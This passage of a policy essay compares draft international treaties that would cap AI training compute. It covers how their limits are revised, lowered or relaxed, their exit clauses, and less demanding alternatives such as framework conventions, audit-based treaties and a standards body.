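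Outsiders face a trade embargo, and both drafts also allow any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The parties promise not to retaliate against one another for them, but a treaty cannot take away an outsider's right to object. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the later draft requires consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its own strike was disproportionate.

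A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it gains little freedom by leaving. During that year it must destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over, and it remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. These terms would stop a state from keeping what it had acquired as a member, as North Korea did, but they also remove most of the reassurance that an exit clause normally gives. An American president who wanted to leave would first have to give up the country's AI industry, under arrangements that China had approved.

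Such a president would more likely ignore the procedure. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. These would make the treaty harder to defy, but would also make states more reluctant to sign it.

### When the limit becomes too lax

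Suppose that two years after either treaty takes effect, researchers find a training method that needs only a tenth as many operations for the same result. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵, so the limit would have to fall to 10²³ to restore the original level of protection. An improvement of this size is plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

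If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, both technical bodies could order a pause in a whole class of training runs before anyone changed the limit. Scher and colleagues also restrict supervised runs to methods on an approved list, so the new method would be illegal above 10²² until the technical body approved it. They further require written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors before a supervised run starts. The book draft has no such list. It requires a developer to report its code in advance, but the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days.

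The limit itself could fall on the first day. In both drafts the director-general, who heads the technical body, may lower it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days. After that, the procedures diverge:

- Under the book draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes. If all fifteen members vote, eight can keep the lower limit, and the United States and China cannot stop them even together. If only ten members attend, the minimum allowed, six votes are enough.
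- Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴.

A member might not even have to wait thirty days under the later draft. One clause gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and another keeps emergency changes in force for thirty days. The commentary suggests that the veto prevails, in which case China could cancel the new limit within hours. The draft also leaves open whether the director-general could issue the same order again on day 31. If so, he might keep the limit down for months, because no single council member could dismiss him under either draft.

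The larger problem is that if the council cannot agree, the limit rises again even though the danger is unchanged, and the two states with a veto are best placed to exploit a lax limit. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it makes the rules hard to weaken, but here either state could weaken them by withholding agreement. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until the council agreed to lift it. Both states would then need protection against an overcautious director-general, perhaps a rule that no emergency order could cut the limit by more than a factor of ten.

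Even a quick vote would not restore the old level of safety. The drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would need an estimated two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. With the new method, it could produce an equally capable model in 73 days. Restoring the two-year delay would require monitoring every cluster of two or more chips, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

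Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, or 27 over the three years between review conferences. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six a year, or 216 over three years. The research restrictions should slow this progress, but a treaty that relied on its review conferences to adjust the limit would soon be out of date.

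### When should a limit rise?

Both drafts have unlimited duration, and neither sets the conditions for lifting its limits. Scher and colleagues suggest some, including a strong record of solving alignment problems (the difficulties of making AI pursue the goals people intend), but leave the choice to governments. Finke examines that choice in detail, assuming a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used in training. Under this treaty, a few outsiders could still develop frontier AI, and no signatory could switch off another's data centres. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

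Finke surveys earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, missile defences, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None includes a test for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set terms for a state that wants to leave before then. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, requires twelve months' notice and does not release a state that is fighting a war. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about fourteen years, after which one party could end it for everyone with two years' notice, as Japan did. Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months instead of three, but this error does not affect the main finding.

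Finke then judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough to develop further, including when companies or governments try to manipulate the result. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to act on its own assessment, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before. If governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke expects them to care most about accuracy, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

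| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty preserved | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No recent incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
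| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The simpler conditions have fairly clear weaknesses. If a limit expires on a set date, companies can stockpile what they need and lobby governments to let it lapse. A record without incidents would show little about the safety of more powerful systems, and a state that wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. If the limit could rise only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

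"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output despite its safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had raised its limit after the first result would have raised it too early.

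The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but a simple calculation gives some idea of how much the result depends on the order of the criteria. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness scores 23 and the absence of incidents 21. Preparedness still leads, by 22 to 21, if sovereignty comes first and accuracy second. If verifiability comes first, followed by accuracy and sovereignty, the absence of incidents leads by 23 to 22. A government that cared most about verifiability might therefore reasonably prefer the absence of incidents, even though it is the cruder condition.

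Finke recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

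This follows the functionalist argument for a trial period, and it preserves more sovereignty than either of the full drafts because no council could impose conditions on a state that rejected them. The weak point is again the default. The limits end unless the parties agree to keep them, so the government most eager to resume development has the strongest bargaining position. If the parties were China and NATO's 32 members, any of the 33 governments could refuse to extend the limits. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories might decide instead, which would help, but that group would surely include both the United States and China.

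The recommendation also deals only with raising the cap. At a threefold improvement each year, a fixed cap would become 243 times as permissive in five years. Finke acknowledges that a cap on computing power does not stop AI from improving. A treaty based on the proposal would therefore also need a procedure for lowering the cap, and the strongest objections to that procedure might come from the states that least disliked the trial period.

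### Is four months the right notice period?

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and signatories need to be free of the treaty by the time the outsider's site opens.

That works only if they notice immediately. Let B be the time the outsider needs to build, D the delay before the signatories detect the project and give notice, and N the notice period, all in months. The signatories are free in time if

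D + N ≤ B

With B and N both at 4, D must be zero. If detection took one month, the outsider could start training a month before the signatories were free to respond. Four months is therefore the longest notice that could work in this scenario. If the outsider took twelve months, as with the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site, the signatories could take eight months to react.

The argument also assumes a high limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. It would not apply to the limit in the two full drafts. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, so an outsider that already had such a cluster would not need to build anything.

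China or the United States should have to give longer notice before leaving, because either would already have its data centres. No single notice period suits both cases, so a treaty could let its parties suspend the limit quickly if inspectors or several intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was close to exceeding it. It could require a year's notice for any other departure.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let a party end it after a minimum term, so it supports delaying exit more than banning it. Great powers would also be much more likely to accept a delay than a ban.

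### Less demanding alternatives

A framework convention would let governments start before they agreed on any limit. They would first set out general aims, create institutions and commit to research, then add binding protocols that each state could accept or refuse. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined the prospects for one on AI. The usual model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which imposed no binding cuts but led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke's proposal would instead impose restrictions at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

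Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, gradual route to their agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year and notify each other before major training runs. The incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 would fit into this sequence.

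The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would allow large training runs but require audits of the model, its security and the company's governance above a threshold of computing power. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. With the more efficient training method, the institutes could stop a dangerous project above the threshold without waiting for a new limit, but they would still need to lower the threshold to catch smaller projects that had become equally dangerous. The treaty would therefore depend less on revision than a ban would, and more on the auditors' judgement.

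In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise focus on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. They argue that governments can constrain this process in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Process rules may go out of date more slowly than numerical thresholds, because a duty to test a model before release still makes sense after training becomes cheaper. But process rules are also less precise, so more depends on who interprets them.

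Robert Trager, who co-wrote the earlier comparison of caps and monopolies, sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager 2026), the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, develops his idea of a standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force. Governments could create it within months through a summit declaration. Its standards might require outside safety evaluations, forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

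The body would examine whether each country had written the standards into its laws, which are public, and would collect data from cloud providers and developers. It would not send inspectors into companies. It would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager points out that the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for making chips.

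This gives smaller countries more leverage over the United States than the Financial Action Task Force had, since American AI companies depend on those supplies. They might not use it, because Washington could retaliate in trade or defence. The body could probably respond quickly to the new training method by publishing a stricter standard, but each government would still have to change its own rules, and nobody could order a foreign company to stop a training run.

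### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Revision | Accession | Exit | Main sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book draft | Council majority for limits; every party for amendments | No procedure; entrants gain chips and a vote | Twelve months, after giving up large clusters | Other states can lower a great power's limit |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | No procedure; entrants gain chips but no vote | Twelve months, after giving up large clusters | Other states must obey two governments |
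| Finke | The parties agree on relaxation conditions within five years | Signatories press others to join | Four months, after extraordinary events | A cap for at least five years, unless a state withdraws |
| Framework convention | New protocols, which bind states that accept them | Separate for the convention and each protocol | Depends on each text | Low at first; grows with each protocol |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Auditors apply the standard case by case | Entrants accept audits of their developers | Vienna Convention defaults, unless negotiators add a clause | Foreign institutes may help to stop a national project |
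| Trager's standards body | Members update common standards | Political commitment and assessment | Legally easy, but a state may lose AI trade | Pressure to rewrite domestic law |

The most serious objection to the book draft is that no great power has let a majority tighten limits on a technology it considered essential to its security. The draft's defenders can reply that a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would see an overly strict limit as the lesser danger. That reply is logically sound, but governments would need to share the conviction before they signed. Setting a minimum below which the limit could not be lowered, or weighting votes by computing power, would make the draft easier to accept for governments that do not share it.

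Scher and colleagues avoid that objection but face another from those without a vote. Their agreement depends on the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to control the supply of chips, yet gives none of them a vote. They answer that the council could admit states with particular leverage over AI. That would be fairer, but each new member would bring another veto and slow the council down.

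American critics object to sharing control at all. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks a call by AI employees for an international effort to pace development. It predicts that a committee would get wide discretion, that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, and that only the United States would slow down. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses the concern about discretion by giving the United States a veto, and the concern about verification by placing inspectors in China. But they admit that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. A president who valued the lead more than the added safety would still have reason to refuse.

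Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a different case against both drafts, based on the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after that treaty, and the article argues that American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. The drafters believe that a single superintelligence could end humanity, so four failures in half a century would be unacceptable for AI even if that record may be tolerable for nuclear weapons. The drafters reply that their treaties deny outsiders the necessary chips and allow force against violators, neither of which the nuclear treaty does to the same extent for nuclear technology. If the article is right about protection, the founders should also offer security guarantees to states that join.

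Under Finke's proposal, one impatient state could let the limits expire just as they became important. Finke could answer that such a state would never have signed a permanent treaty, so five years of limits are better than none. That is true if the organisation makes real progress on safety during those years, but otherwise companies will resume with better algorithms and more chips than they had at the start.

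A framework convention may lead to years of meetings before it restricts anything. Supporters can point out that the Montreal Protocol came only two years after the Vienna Convention, its framework, and that an AI convention could include temporary limits from the start. Those limits would bring back much of the sovereignty cost that the framework was meant to avoid.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a national institute may hesitate to stop its own country's leading company. Letting foreign institutes take part in the audit and publish any disagreement would make favouritism harder to hide, but it would also expose the company's methods to rivals.

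Trager's standards body has the opposite problem, because a country can pass an excellent law and fail to enforce it. Data from cloud providers would reveal some of these failures. Countries would give up less sovereignty than under any proposal with a binding limit, and the body could start soonest. Trager presents it as a foundation for stronger measures. But if the United States or China decided to race ahead, the body could do little more than advise other countries to stop trading with that country.
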